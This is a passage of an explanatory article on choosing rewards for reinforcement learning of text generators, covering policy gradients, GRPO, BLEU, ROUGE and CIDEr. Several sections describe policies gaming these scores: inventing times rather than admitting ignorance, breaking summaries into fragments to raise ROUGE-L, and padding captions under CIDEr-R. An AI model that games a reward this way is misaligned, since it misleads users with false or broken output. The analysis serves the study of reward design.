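# Choosing a reward for language generation: n-gram similarity scores and task completion

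## How a reward trains a text generator

A text generator is a program that takes an input and produces text, such as a translation of a sentence, a caption for an image, a summary of an article, or a reply to a customer. Most are now neural networks, which developers often train in two stages. They first train the network to imitate text that people have written. They may then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the network writes outputs, a procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and training adjusts the network to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Any procedure that returns a number can supply the reward. For example, a developer might count how many phrases a reply shares with a human agent's reply, or check whether the customer got a table at the right restaurant. Networks trained on these two rewards can write very differently.

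### Writing and copying, one token at a time

A text generator writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. RBC Borealis' *Tutorial #7* maps this onto the vocabulary of reinforcement learning: choosing the next token is an action, and the probability distribution over possible next tokens is the policy. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of a whole output:

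$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ an output of $T$ tokens, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before position $t$, and $\theta$ the network's adjustable parameters. Training changes $\theta$, which moves probability from some outputs to others.

Supervised training uses references, texts that serve as model answers. At each position, the network receives the input and the reference up to that point, and training raises the probability of the reference's next token. Training minimises $-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(w_t \mid x, w_{<t})$, where $x$ is the input and $w$ is the reference. Every token has the same weight in the sum, whether it is an article or a departure time.

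In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) described two faults in this procedure. The first, which they called exposure bias, is that the network only continues human-written text during training but has to continue its own text in use, so its mistakes accumulate. An earlier fix fed the network some of its own words during training but still took each target word from the same position in the reference, so the target can be wrong. If the reference reads "I took a long walk" and the network has written "I took a walk", the next target is "walk" again.

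The other fault was that researchers trained models on next-token prediction but judged them with scores for whole outputs, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the n-grams (runs of consecutive words) that an output shares with a reference. Training directly on such a score is awkward because it is not differentiable. As RBC Borealis explains, one can compute BLEU for a finished sentence but cannot tell from the score how to change the sentence smoothly to improve it.

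### The policy gradient

Reinforcement learning gets round this, since it never needs the derivative of the score. The aim is to maximise the average reward $r(x,y)$ over outputs that the policy itself writes. Changing $\theta$ does not alter the score of any particular sentence, only how often that sentence appears, so the derivative falls entirely on the probabilities:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

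The algorithm samples an output, scores it, and finds the change in parameters that would make that output more likely. It then moves the parameters in that direction in proportion to how far the reward exceeds a baseline $b$, or in the opposite direction if the reward falls short. The baseline is an estimate of the expected reward. Without it, a score that is always positive would push up the probability of every sampled output, good or bad, and the policy would improve only because the good ones were pushed up more. Subtracting $b$ makes the estimate of the direction much less noisy and, as long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled output, leaves the average direction the same.

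The reward is one number for the whole output. The output's log-probability, $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, is a sum over its tokens, so when a single wrong digit gives a reply a low score, training lowers the probability of every token in the reply, including the correct ones. It takes many samples that differ only in that digit for training to isolate it as the cause of the low score.

RBC Borealis explains that if human references replace the policy's own samples, the reinforcement learning objective reduces to the supervised one, because each reference matches itself perfectly and every reward is 1. Reinforcement learning therefore differs from supervised training in that it uses the policy's own outputs and rewards that vary between outputs.

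Training with a reward also requires a decent starting policy. With a vocabulary of about 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, a random policy will almost never produce a sentence worth rewarding, and Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain reward training to converge within a reasonable time. They trained with supervision first, then applied the reward to only the last two or three words of each output and extended it backwards in steps until it covered the whole sentence. Compared with supervised training alone, this raised BLEU from 17.74 to 20.73 for German–English translation and from 27.8 to 29.16 for image captions, and raised a ROUGE score for headlines from 13.01 to 16.22.

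### Group comparison and the KL penalty

Ranzato and colleagues trained a small regression model to supply the baseline. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls the workhorse for improving reasoning in language models, takes it from the policy's other attempts. For each input the policy writes a group of $G$ outputs, and each output's advantage, the number that takes the place of $r - b$, is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

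$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The method also clips each update so that one batch cannot change the probabilities very much. Some invented groups of eight illustrate the arithmetic.

| Rewards in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| one 1, seven 0s | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 for the success, −0.38 for each failure |
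| four 1s, four 0s | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 and −1 |
| four at 0.31, four at 0.30 | 0.305 | 0.005 | +1 and −1 |
| all equal | the common value | 0 | 0, by convention |

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the division has the side effect of giving a rare success a large push. The third row matters more for choosing a reward. Because the division erases scale, a difference of 0.01 in an n-gram score, which may reflect only the choice of a synonym, affects the policy as much as the difference between a completed booking and a failed one.

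Developers often add a cost for straying from the model that training started with. The KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler) is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of how much more likely the policy now makes an output than the starting model $\pi_0$ did, on a logarithmic scale. The full objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

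Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, used such a term when they trained a captioning model on a task reward, because that training otherwise overwrites what the model knows about ordinary language, a problem they called language drift. The penalty keeps the policy close to its earlier behavior, good or bad, and doesn't measure whether an output is right. Its strength depends on $\lambda$, for which Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, give 0.001 as the current standard. At that setting, an output that has become ten times as likely adds about 0.0023 to the penalty, which is very little compared with a reward of 1. Many implementations drop the term altogether, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR*.

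### No difference, no learning

If all the outputs in a group earn the same reward, as in the last row of the table, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. *ExTra* (2026) proves this and adds that only the KL penalty, if there is one, still affects the update. With a pass-or-fail reward, *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that the advantages are all zero exactly when the outputs are all right or all wrong.

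Prakash and Buvanesh showed that training can stall completely. They asked a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each, which it never managed before training. Its success rate stayed at zero under plain group-based training and under three more elaborate methods meant for scarce rewards. Training worked when they mixed in an equal number of easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes. The model could sometimes solve these, and the skill carried over to the large ones. The choice of easier graphs mattered, because after practice on graphs with two branches, the model often tried two branches of the large graph and then answered. *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO, addresses stalled training by using only inputs for which some but not all of the sampled answers are correct.

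A graded score is less likely to produce exact ties, but it can still provide too little training signal. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) rewarded a translation system for 1,600 languages with an equal mix of an n-gram score and a learned quality metric. After supervised training, the policy's choices varied so little that standard GRPO ran into vanishing gradients. Training then switched to DAPO with groups of 64 outputs and restored the KL penalty. For single sentences translated into English, a learned metric rose from 0.732 to 0.741 on one test set.

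Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when reward variance is low. Reward variance is half the average squared difference in reward between two outputs sampled independently from the policy. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance multiplies that lower bound by ten. This holds however accurately the reward ranks outputs. Training with a perfectly accurate reward can therefore be slower than training with a cruder one that gives the policy's likely outputs more widely spread scores, and the same reward may work well for one policy and hardly at all for another. The theorem covers the plain objective, before any division by a group's standard deviation. That division can magnify small differences in reward,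 but it can't create differences when the outputs all receive the same reward.

The policy learns only from differences in reward between the outputs it samples, so it cannot learn a better phrasing that it never samples. The reward also puts no pressure on features that don't change the score. If the reward is for securing a booking, a reply in garbled English that secures it scores the same as one in good English that does.

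### The words, or what the words bring about

That example shows the main division between rewards. A similarity reward compares the generated words with those of a reference text. A task-completion reward depends on what happens after a program, model or person uses the generated words, so any wording that leads to the same result gets the same reward.

Lazaridou and colleagues distinguished "structural" learning, which concerns how language looks, from "functional" learning, which concerns what people accomplish with it. Their structural learning was supervised training on captions. N-gram rewards are also structural, since they measure resemblance to existing text. Their functional learning used a game in which a speaker describes a target image and a listener has to pick it out from a pair. The speaker receives +1 if the listener picks correctly and −1 if not.

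People also played the game, and their results show that a caption can match the references and still fail at the task. The human speaker could only send captions that other people had already written for the target image. When the speaker picked one at random, without seeing the other image, human listeners chose correctly 81% of the time on pairs of similar images. When the speaker could see both images and pick a caption that distinguished them, listeners chose correctly 97% of the time. Every caption was a reference, so a similarity score would have been at its maximum in both conditions. The captions that failed were fluent and true but left out the detail the listener needed.

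The training rule can use either kind of number as a reward. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran GRPO with BLEU as the reward to train models to follow general instructions, while others run GRPO with a reward that checks a mathematical answer.

Several common rewards fall between the two kinds:

- A learned translation metric is a neural network trained on people's quality ratings, so it can credit a good paraphrase that shares few words with the reference; *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) describes training translators on BLEU, on such a metric, or on the sum of the two.
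- A preference reward model learns from pairs of outputs that people or AI systems have ranked, and it scores new outputs by how well they would be liked, usually with no reference at all.
- A content check computed from a reference looks only at the parts that matter: the reward in Tencent's *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) includes the share of key terms on which the translation and the reference agree.

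All of these still score the text rather than its effects. Checking a mathematical answer is a borderline case of task completion because it also compares strings, but only the final answer has to match and the rest of the wording can vary.

### Metrics and reward models

Researchers use an evaluation metric to measure how good a system is, and a training algorithm uses a reward model to determine which outputs to encourage. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that these are largely the same tool. Both take in generated text and return a score meant to agree with human judgement, though metrics tend to cover one narrow quality and reward models many tasks at once. The history supports his argument, since the first rewards for text generation were n-gram metrics. Metrics of meaning came next, and researchers developed preference models alongside them with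 little reference to the earlier work. By his count, citations between the two fields make up fewer than 10% of the papers cited.

The neglected metrics can sometimes compete with much larger models. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, on a benchmark of difficult comparisons built for reward models. It picked the better English-to-Chinese translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for the much larger GPT-4o, but from Chinese to English it scored only 59%, compared with GPT-4o's 77%. BLEU also does better than its reputation suggests. Chang and colleagues found that, with five references written by language models, BLEU matched people's choices between two chatbot answers 74.2% of the time. A reward model with 8 billion parameters matched them 76.7% of the time, and always choosing the longer answer did so 65.1% of the time.

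Gehrmann cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and does not conclude that one score should be used for both training and evaluation. The 2015 experiments contain an example. Ranzato and colleagues trained one headline-generation model on ROUGE and another on BLEU, and each did best on the score it was trained on. The ROUGE-trained model got a BLEU of 5.80, worse than the 8.16 of the supervised model, which was trained without a reward.

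## Calculating an n-gram reward and seeing what it pays for

BLEU began as a cheap way to evaluate translation systems. Papineni et al. (2002) describe its central idea as this: the closer a machine translation is to a professional human translation, the better it is. To score well, an output has to match a reference in length, choice of words and word order. The same calculation works for any text that has a reference, so it can serve as a reward for captions or customer replies as well as translations.

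### BLEU step by step

The calculation starts with precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. It needs a cap, because otherwise an output consisting of the word "the" seven times would have perfect single-word precision against any reference containing "the". BLEU therefore gives credit for each n-gram at most as many times as the reference contains it. If the reference has "the" twice, the seven-word output gets 2/7. For n-grams $g$ of length $n$, the clipped precision is

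$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min(\text{count of } g \text{ in the output},\ \text{count of } g \text{ in the reference})}{\text{number of } n\text{-grams in the output}}$$

The standard version calculates $p_1$ to $p_4$ and takes their geometric mean, the fourth root of their product. Precision alone would favour very short outputs, since a two-word fragment copied from the reference contains no errors. A brevity penalty deals with that. If the output has $c$ tokens and the reference has $r$, the full score is

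$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & c \le r \end{cases}$$

With several references, each n-gram's count is capped at its highest count in any single reference, and $r$ is the length of the reference closest in length to the output.

Papineni took matches of single words as evidence that a translation has the right content, and matches of longer runs as evidence that it is fluent. Results in *ORANGE* (Lin and Och, 2004) fit this. Across eight Chinese-to-English systems, BLEU on single words correlated at 0.86 with human ratings of content and 0.81 with ratings of fluency. With runs of up to four words, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.86. The usual maximum of four words therefore favours fluency somewhat.

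### Smoothing for single sentences

BLEU was designed to score whole documents, where at least one sentence nearly always shares a four-word sequence with its reference. Reinforcement learning scores one output at a time. Because BLEU takes a geometric mean of its n-gram precisions, a good sentence that shares no four-word sequence with the reference scores zero, the same as gibberish. If every output in a GRPO group scores zero, the rewards are all equal and give the policy no learning signal.

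Smoothing makes the score usable for a single sentence by replacing the zeros. Lin and Och add one to both the number of matches and the number of n-grams for every $n$ above 1, so 0 matches out of 6 becomes 1 out of 7. *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU* (Chen and Cherry, 2014) compared seven methods on pairs of translations that people had ranked. For translation into English, the rank correlation with people's choices was 0.165 without smoothing, 0.226 with Lin and Och's method and 0.236 with the best method. Those correlations correspond to agreement on about 58%, 61% and 62% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Even with smoothing, the score is a weak way to compare two sentences.

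Add-one smoothing gives credit for matches that don't exist. Short outputs get more of this credit, because adding one changes the ratio of matched to total n-grams more when the counts are small. Chen and Cherry designed one of their smoothing methods to correct this.

### Three replies about a train

Suppose a customer asks when the next train to Cambridge leaves and from which platform. The reference reply is "the train to cambridge leaves at 9:15 from platform 4", which has ten tokens. The policy samples three replies. The table gives each reply's matches before smoothing and its final score with Lin and Och's smoothing.

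| Output | 1-grams | 2-grams | 3-grams | 4-grams | Brevity penalty | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "the train to cambridge leaves at 9:45 from platform 4" | 9/10 | 7/9 | 5/8 | 3/7 | 1 | 0.70 |
| B: "your cambridge train departs platform 4 at 9:15" | 6/8 | 2/7 | 0/6 | 0/5 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| C: "the train to cambridge leaves from platform 4" | 8/8 | 6/7 | 4/6 | 2/5 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

In A, the wrong time spoils one single word, two pairs, three triples and four runs of four. After smoothing, the score is

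$$\left(\tfrac{9}{10}\cdot\tfrac{8}{10}\cdot\tfrac{6}{9}\cdot\tfrac{4}{8}\right)^{1/4} = 0.24^{1/4} \approx 0.70$$

B has eight tokens, so its brevity penalty is $e^{1-10/8} \approx 0.78$. Its only matching pairs are "platform 4" and "at 9:15", and it has no longer matches at all:

$$0.78\cdot\left(\tfrac{6}{8}\cdot\tfrac{3}{8}\cdot\tfrac{1}{7}\cdot\tfrac{1}{6}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.22$$

C makes no false statement and copies the reference closely, but it pays the same brevity penalty as B and ends at 0.58.

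Only B gives the customer both the right time and platform, so a pass/fail task reward would be 1 for B and 0 for the other two. Converting each set of rewards into GRPO advantages shows which outputs training would make more or less likely.

| Output | Advantage under BLEU | Advantage under pass/fail |
|---|---|---|
| A, wrong time | +0.98 | −0.71 |
| B, right time and platform | −1.37 | +1.41 |
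| C, no time | +0.40 | −0.71 |

Each output's advantage applies to all of its tokens. Under BLEU, training on this group makes the policy more likely to write "9:45" where A wrote it and less likely to write "9:15" where B did. The choice of smoothing hardly matters here. Replacing each zero count with 0.1, another method that Chen and Cherry tested, lowers B's score to 0.07 but keeps the outputs in the same order, with advantages of +0.93, −1.39 and +0.46. Counting only single words also keeps this order, with scores of 0.90, 0.58 and 0.78.

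In this example, an exact copy of the reference gets the maximum BLEU score of 1, and it is a correct answer. If the policy also samples this copy, the copy's advantage is +1.34, A's falls to +0.26, C's becomes −0.16 and B's becomes −1.45. Training will therefore push a policy that can produce the correct time and learn the reference's wording towards a reply that serves the customer. However, it still reinforces A, which gives the wrong time, and most strongly discourages B, which is correct but worded differently.

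The incentives are worse for a policy that has no way to find out the time. Leaving the time out scores 0.58, and saying it is unknown, as in "the train to cambridge leaves at an unknown time from platform 4", scores 0.57. Inventing a time scores 1 if the guess is right and 0.70 if it is wrong, so even a guess with no chance of being right scores higher than either alternative. The pass/fail reward also favors guessing if the guess has some chance of being right, because it gives wrong and missing times the same 0. To discourage guessing, a designer has to score a wrong time below a missing one.

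### How ROUGE and CIDEr differ

ROUGE, which Lin, in *ROUGE*, introduced for judging summaries, is built on recall. It divides the matches by the number of n-grams in the reference instead of the number in the output:

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\text{matching } n\text{-grams}}{n\text{-grams in the reference}}$$

This measures how much of the reference the output covers, and it doesn't penalize added material. A reply listing every departure time of the morning would have perfect single-word recall if it also contained the reference's other words. A common variant, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing the sequence's length by the reference's length gives recall, dividing it by the output's length gives precision, and the score combines the two. With equal weight on both, A scores 0.90, B 0.33 and C 0.89.

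Lin's example shows how little ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L capture of a sentence's meaning. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", the outputs "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" have the same ROUGE-2 score, since each shares one word pair with it. ROUGE-L gives them different scores, 0.75 and 0.5, but 0.5 is high for a sentence that reverses who killed whom.

CIDEr is a score for image captions that gives more weight to rarer n-grams. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, first reduce words to their stems, so that "fishes" and "fishing" match. They then represent each caption as a list of weights, one for each n-gram $k$:

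$$g_k = \frac{\text{count of } k \text{ in the caption}}{\text{all } n\text{-grams in the caption}} \times \log\frac{\text{number of images}}{\text{number of images with } k \text{ in a reference}}$$

An n-gram that occurs in the references for every image has a weight of zero. The score for each $n$ is the average cosine similarity between the output's list $\mathbf{g}^n(c)$ and that of each of the $m$ references $s_j$, and CIDEr is the plain average over $n = 1$ to 4:

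$$\text{CIDEr}_n = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\mathbf{g}^n(c)\cdot \mathbf{g}^n(s_j)}{\lVert \mathbf{g}^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert \mathbf{g}^n(s_j)\rVert}$$

*Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015) describes an evaluation server that uses CIDEr-D, a modified form of CIDEr that is harder to game. CIDEr-D clips repeated n-grams as BLEU does and multiplies each comparison by $e^{-d^2/72}$, where $d$ is the difference in length between output and reference. A difference of two words lowers the score by about 5%, and a difference of twenty lowers it by more than 99%. This penalty suits captions of around ten words. *CIDEr-R* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2021) applied CIDEr-D to Portuguese captions that averaged 38 words and varied widely in length, where policies could reduce the penalty by padding their captions with repeated words.

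These differences can matter in training. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) compared three kinds of overlap score (BLEU, several forms of ROUGE, and METEOR) as rewards for answering spoken questions. Training on a score usually gave the best result on that score but somewhat worse results on the others, and BLEU gave the best average.

### One token among many

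BLEU does not weight words by importance. How much a changed token lowers the score depends on how many of the output's n-grams include it, and so on its position. In the train example, changing the time lowers the score by 0.30, to 0.70. Replacing "leaves" with "departs" lowers it by the same amount because it affects exactly as many n-grams, even though it changes nothing for the customer. Changing "platform 4" to "platform 5" lowers the score by only 0.11, because the last token belongs to just one n-gram of each length. A reply that sends the customer to the wrong platform therefore scores 0.89, well above a correct reply with a synonym in the middle.

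A sentence that leaves out a negation can also score higher than a correct paraphrase. With the reference "the train to cambridge does not stop at ely today", dropping "not" reverses the message but still scores 0.70, while the correct paraphrase "the cambridge train will not call at ely today" scores 0.28.

However, n-gram overlap does sometimes reward the fact that matters. Chang and colleagues give the example of a request for the world's population in 2000, answered in Ukrainian and English. The better answer scored 0.18 and the worse one 0.10, partly because the better one shared the figure 6.1 with the reference. A matching number can decide which answer scores higher when both are about equally far from the reference in style. In the train example, the style differs as well, and it affects the score more than the number does. The same study found that BLEU agreed poorly with reward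 models on mathematics and reasoning, probably because equivalent expressions can look quite different.

### Many outputs, one score

In 2006 Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, made a more general objection. BLEU checks word order only within matching n-grams. Wherever two neighbouring words in the output do not form a pair found in a reference, one can cut the sentence and shuffle the pieces without losing a match. An output with $k$ tokens and $b$ matching pairs falls into $k-b$ pieces, which gives

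$$(k-b)!$$

orderings with at least the same score. Their example was a machine translation about a prisoner's flight to Miami, with 18 tokens and 10 matching pairs, so it had $8! = 40{,}320$ orderings. Nearly all of them are nonsense. For some sentences from one of the better systems of the time, the number exceeded $10^{73}$.

Reply B has six pieces: "your", "cambridge", "train", "departs", "platform 4" and "at 9:15". All 720 orderings score 0.22, including "departs at 9:15 your platform 4 train cambridge". Reply A has only three pieces and six orderings, and an exact copy of the reference has only one ordering. Callison-Burch and colleagues noted that the closer an output gets to a reference, the less freedom there is to reorder it.

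Replacing "9:45" in reply A with any other word absent from the reference would not change the score. For example, "the train to cambridge leaves at banana from platform 4" would also score 0.70.

A policy that starts from a fluent language model rarely samples scrambled sentences, so few of these orderings are ever scored. The ties matter mainly because the policy gets no extra reward for choosing a grammatical ordering over a scrambled one with the same score. Good grammar therefore depends on the starting model and any penalty for moving away from it.

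Callison-Burch and colleagues also showed that real translations can have similar n-gram overlap with a reference but differ greatly in quality. In one example, the reference said that Iran's foreign minister would boycott a conference. One system's garbled version left out the boycott, and the two judges scored its content 2 and 3 out of 5. Another version said that he "will not attend", which BLEU could not match with "would boycott", and the judges scored it 4 and 5. The garbled version had slightly more single-word matches, and both had 15 matching three-word sequences.

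The second version came from an entry that people ranked first among the Arabic-to-English systems in a 2005 evaluation and BLEU ranked sixth. English speakers had helped produce it by choosing among machine translations of phrases and editing the result. BLEU explained 14% of the variation in human ratings of content across the seven entries, but 87% when this entry was excluded. The researchers suggested that BLEU may be valid only for comparing similar systems. That is mildly encouraging for its use as a reward, because the outputs in a GRPO group all come from one policy. But it also means that BLEU may be least reliable for outputs that are good in an unusual way, which a developer might hope reinforcement learning would find.

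### The safest output is a consensus

Different people would answer the same request in different words, and the policy doesn't know which answer the dataset holds. The best it can do is to write the output with the highest average score over the likely references. If $u(y,w)$ is the score of output $y$ against reference $w$, that output is

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y}\ \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p(w \mid x)}\big[u(y,w)\big]$$

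A policy's average reward is a weighted average of its outputs' scores, so it is highest when all the weight is on the top-scoring output. Without a KL penalty, the ideal policy under BLEU would therefore give the same answer to an input every time. Supervised training, by contrast, teaches a policy to produce each kind of answer about as often as people do.

Suppose that 70% of the trains in the data leave from platform 4 and the policy cannot tell which ones do. If the policy gets everything else right, writing "platform 4" in every reply has an expected score of about 0.97, while leaving out the platform scores 0.65. The policy scores highest with a template that fills each unknown slot with the most common value.

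*Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) uses the same formula to choose among translations sampled from an already trained model, with the model's own samples in place of the references. This shows what a similarity score favours without the complications of reward training. In *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller and Sennrich (2021) tried the method with several scores. For Azerbaijani to English, the references averaged 15.5 tokens, translations chosen by BLEU averaged 14.4, and those chosen by a score that puts more weight on recall averaged 15.9. The chosen translations also overused common words and underused rare ones. Müller and Sennrich point out that rare words appear in few samples, so a translation containing one matches few of the other samples.

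Consensus has advantages too. A fluent translation unrelated to the source resembles few other samples, so it scores badly. Müller and Sennrich also trained models on data in which some of the "translations" were copies of the source sentence. When about 10% of the examples were copies, the usual search for the most probable output produced copies about half the time, while choosing by consensus produced them less than 10% of the time.

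For some tasks, the designer wants the consensus. Lin considered it reasonable to prefer a summary that resembles the consensus among reference summaries, and Vedantam and colleagues built CIDEr to measure how closely an image description matches the consensus among human descriptions. One of their images shows a long-haired cow, and "A cow is standing in a field" is closer to what most people wrote than "This horned creature is getting his picture taken." They also observed that people often don't judge the most typical description to be the best.

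### What more references and rarity weights repair

BLEU allows for several references, but Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) noted that translation researchers very often scored single sentences against just one. Adding references is the most direct way to reduce the penalty on paraphrase. If the train example had a second reference, "your cambridge train departs from platform 4 at 9:15", B's score would rise from 0.22 to 0.66. But C's score would also rise to 0.66, and A, which gives the wrong time, would still score highest at 0.70. B would score highest if a reference matched its wording exactly, but no practical set of references covers every good way of saying something.

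Vedantam and colleagues collected 50 descriptions for each image and found that most scores agreed better with people's judgments as the number of references grew. Reference quality also matters. Chang and colleagues tested single references written by different language models. BLEU agreed with people's choices between two chatbot replies more than 72% of the time when a strong model wrote the reference, but 60.9% of the time when a model with 0.5 billion parameters wrote it, which is worse than always choosing the longer reply. Very long references also did worse, probably because their many unmatched n-grams obscured the differences between the replies.

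When there are several references, BLEU can draw matches from all of them at once, so it can reward an output that combines pieces that don't belong together. Callison-Burch and colleagues describe a translation that contains both "carry" and "take" for a single source word, because different references used different verbs.

Rarity weights address the other fault, that "9:15" counts for no more than "at". In a hypothetical collection of 1,000 replies, "the", "train", "to", "at", "from" and "platform" occur in every reply. "Your", "leaves" and "departs" each occur in 500 replies, "4" in 125, "cambridge" in 100, and "9:15" and "9:45" in 20 each. CIDEr's formula then gives "leaves" a rarity weight of 0.69 and "9:15" a weight of 3.91. Using single words only, A scores 0.40, B 0.97 and C 0.63. The correct reply, B, scores highest, and C, which omits the time, scores higher than A, which gives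 the wrong time.

The longer n-grams undo much of this. B shares no run of three or four words with the reference, so two of the four terms in CIDEr's average are zero and its total cannot exceed 0.5. A designer who cares about particular facts could use only the single-word term, but it ignores word order, so a reply that swapped the platforms of two trains would get the same score.

Rarity is also only a rough guide to importance. "Not" is a common word, and if it occurred in half of the replies, it would have the same low weight as "leaves". If nearly every train left from platform 4, the "4" would get almost no weight, even though a passenger would need it just as much. An unusual but accurate word lowers the score if no reference contains it, because its high weight makes the output's list less similar to the references' lists.

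## What policies trained on n-gram scores have learned to write

Until about 2021, most experiments with n-gram rewards used small networks built for one job, such as translating sentences, summarising news or captioning images. In 2025, researchers tried the same rewards on general-purpose language models and got better results. Training on a score usually raises it, so a higher score is weak evidence that the text improved. Readers' judgments and other checks of the text are more useful evidence.

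### Translation: a higher BLEU and the same human rating

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a translator that Google trained on reference translations and then refined with a reward called GLEU. GLEU pools all n-grams of one to four tokens, calculates precision and recall, and takes the smaller of the two. The three replies about the Cambridge train score 0.71, 0.24 and 0.59, almost the same as their smoothed BLEU scores. During refinement, Google kept the supervised objective, with a small weight, to stabilise training.

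For English to French, reward training raised the average BLEU of a single model from 38.95 to 39.92. For English to German, it raised BLEU by about 0.4 on the development data, but BLEU on the test data fell from 24.67 to 24.60. Google then combined eight English–French models and asked bilingual raters to score translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6. Reward training raised the combined system's BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16, but its average rating went from 4.46 to 4.44. The raters could tell systems apart, since they gave an older phrase-based translator 3.87 and human translators 4.82.

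Google offered three possible reasons: too few sentences, a BLEU gain too small for raters to notice, or a mismatch between BLEU and what raters value. The experiment can't distinguish between them. Google left reward training out of its later experiments on production data because it doubted that the method improved anything except BLEU.

The policy learned something useful, but a method that needs less computation could achieve most of the same gain in BLEU. Before reward training, Google raised BLEU on the development data from 30.3 to 31.4 by correcting for length and penalising untranslated source words when the program chose among candidate translations. After reward training, the same changes raised BLEU only from 32.0 to 32.2. Google's explanation was that the policy had already learned to avoid omissions and additions, which lower GLEU. Reward training therefore added 1.7 points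 without these changes, but only 0.8 with them.

### Summaries that break into fragments

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a news summariser in three ways: with supervision alone, with supervision followed by a ROUGE-L reward, and with supervision followed by a mixture of the reward and the supervised objective. For 100 articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 without knowing which model wrote it.

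| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Reward and supervision mixed | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the highest scores on both forms of ROUGE wrote the summaries that people liked least. Its most common fault was a run of short, broken sentences near the end. Its summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button starts well, then breaks into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and finally single words such as "In" and "And". That summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the supervised model's summary of the same article.

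The formula for ROUGE-L makes it easy to see why such scraps can pay. With equal weight on precision and recall, the score is

$$F = \frac{2L}{c+r}$$

where $L$ is the length of the longest shared sequence, $c$ that of the output and $r$ that of the reference. Suppose the policy adds one more word, which has a probability $q$ of extending the shared sequence. The expected score becomes $2(L+q)/(c+r+1)$, which is higher than before whenever

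$$q > \frac{L}{c+r} = \frac{F}{2}$$

At a score of 0.39, adding a word raises the expected score if the word has more than about a 20% chance of a match. The shared sequence may have gaps, so the new word doesn't have to fit its neighbours. Stray common words can meet that condition, and the score doesn't penalize the broken grammar.

ROUGE-2 created different incentives. When Paulus and colleagues used it as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) suggests that a policy trained on ROUGE may lose what supervised training had taught it about language. The mixed objective supports this explanation, since it continued the supervised training and removed the fragments.

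Adding supervised training fixed the grammar, but the output could still be false. In the Button example, the mixed model wrote that Button "was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which is false and barely makes sense. The supervised model invented a trip to Azerbaijan.

Three years later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) compared ROUGE with a reward model trained on people's choices between summaries. Human judges found that optimising the reward model gave better summaries than optimising ROUGE. For Reddit posts, they also preferred the summaries from the policy trained with the reward model to the human-written references. ROUGE does not reward improving on the reference, because a summary scores highest when it reproduces the reference.

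### Captions that stop before the last word

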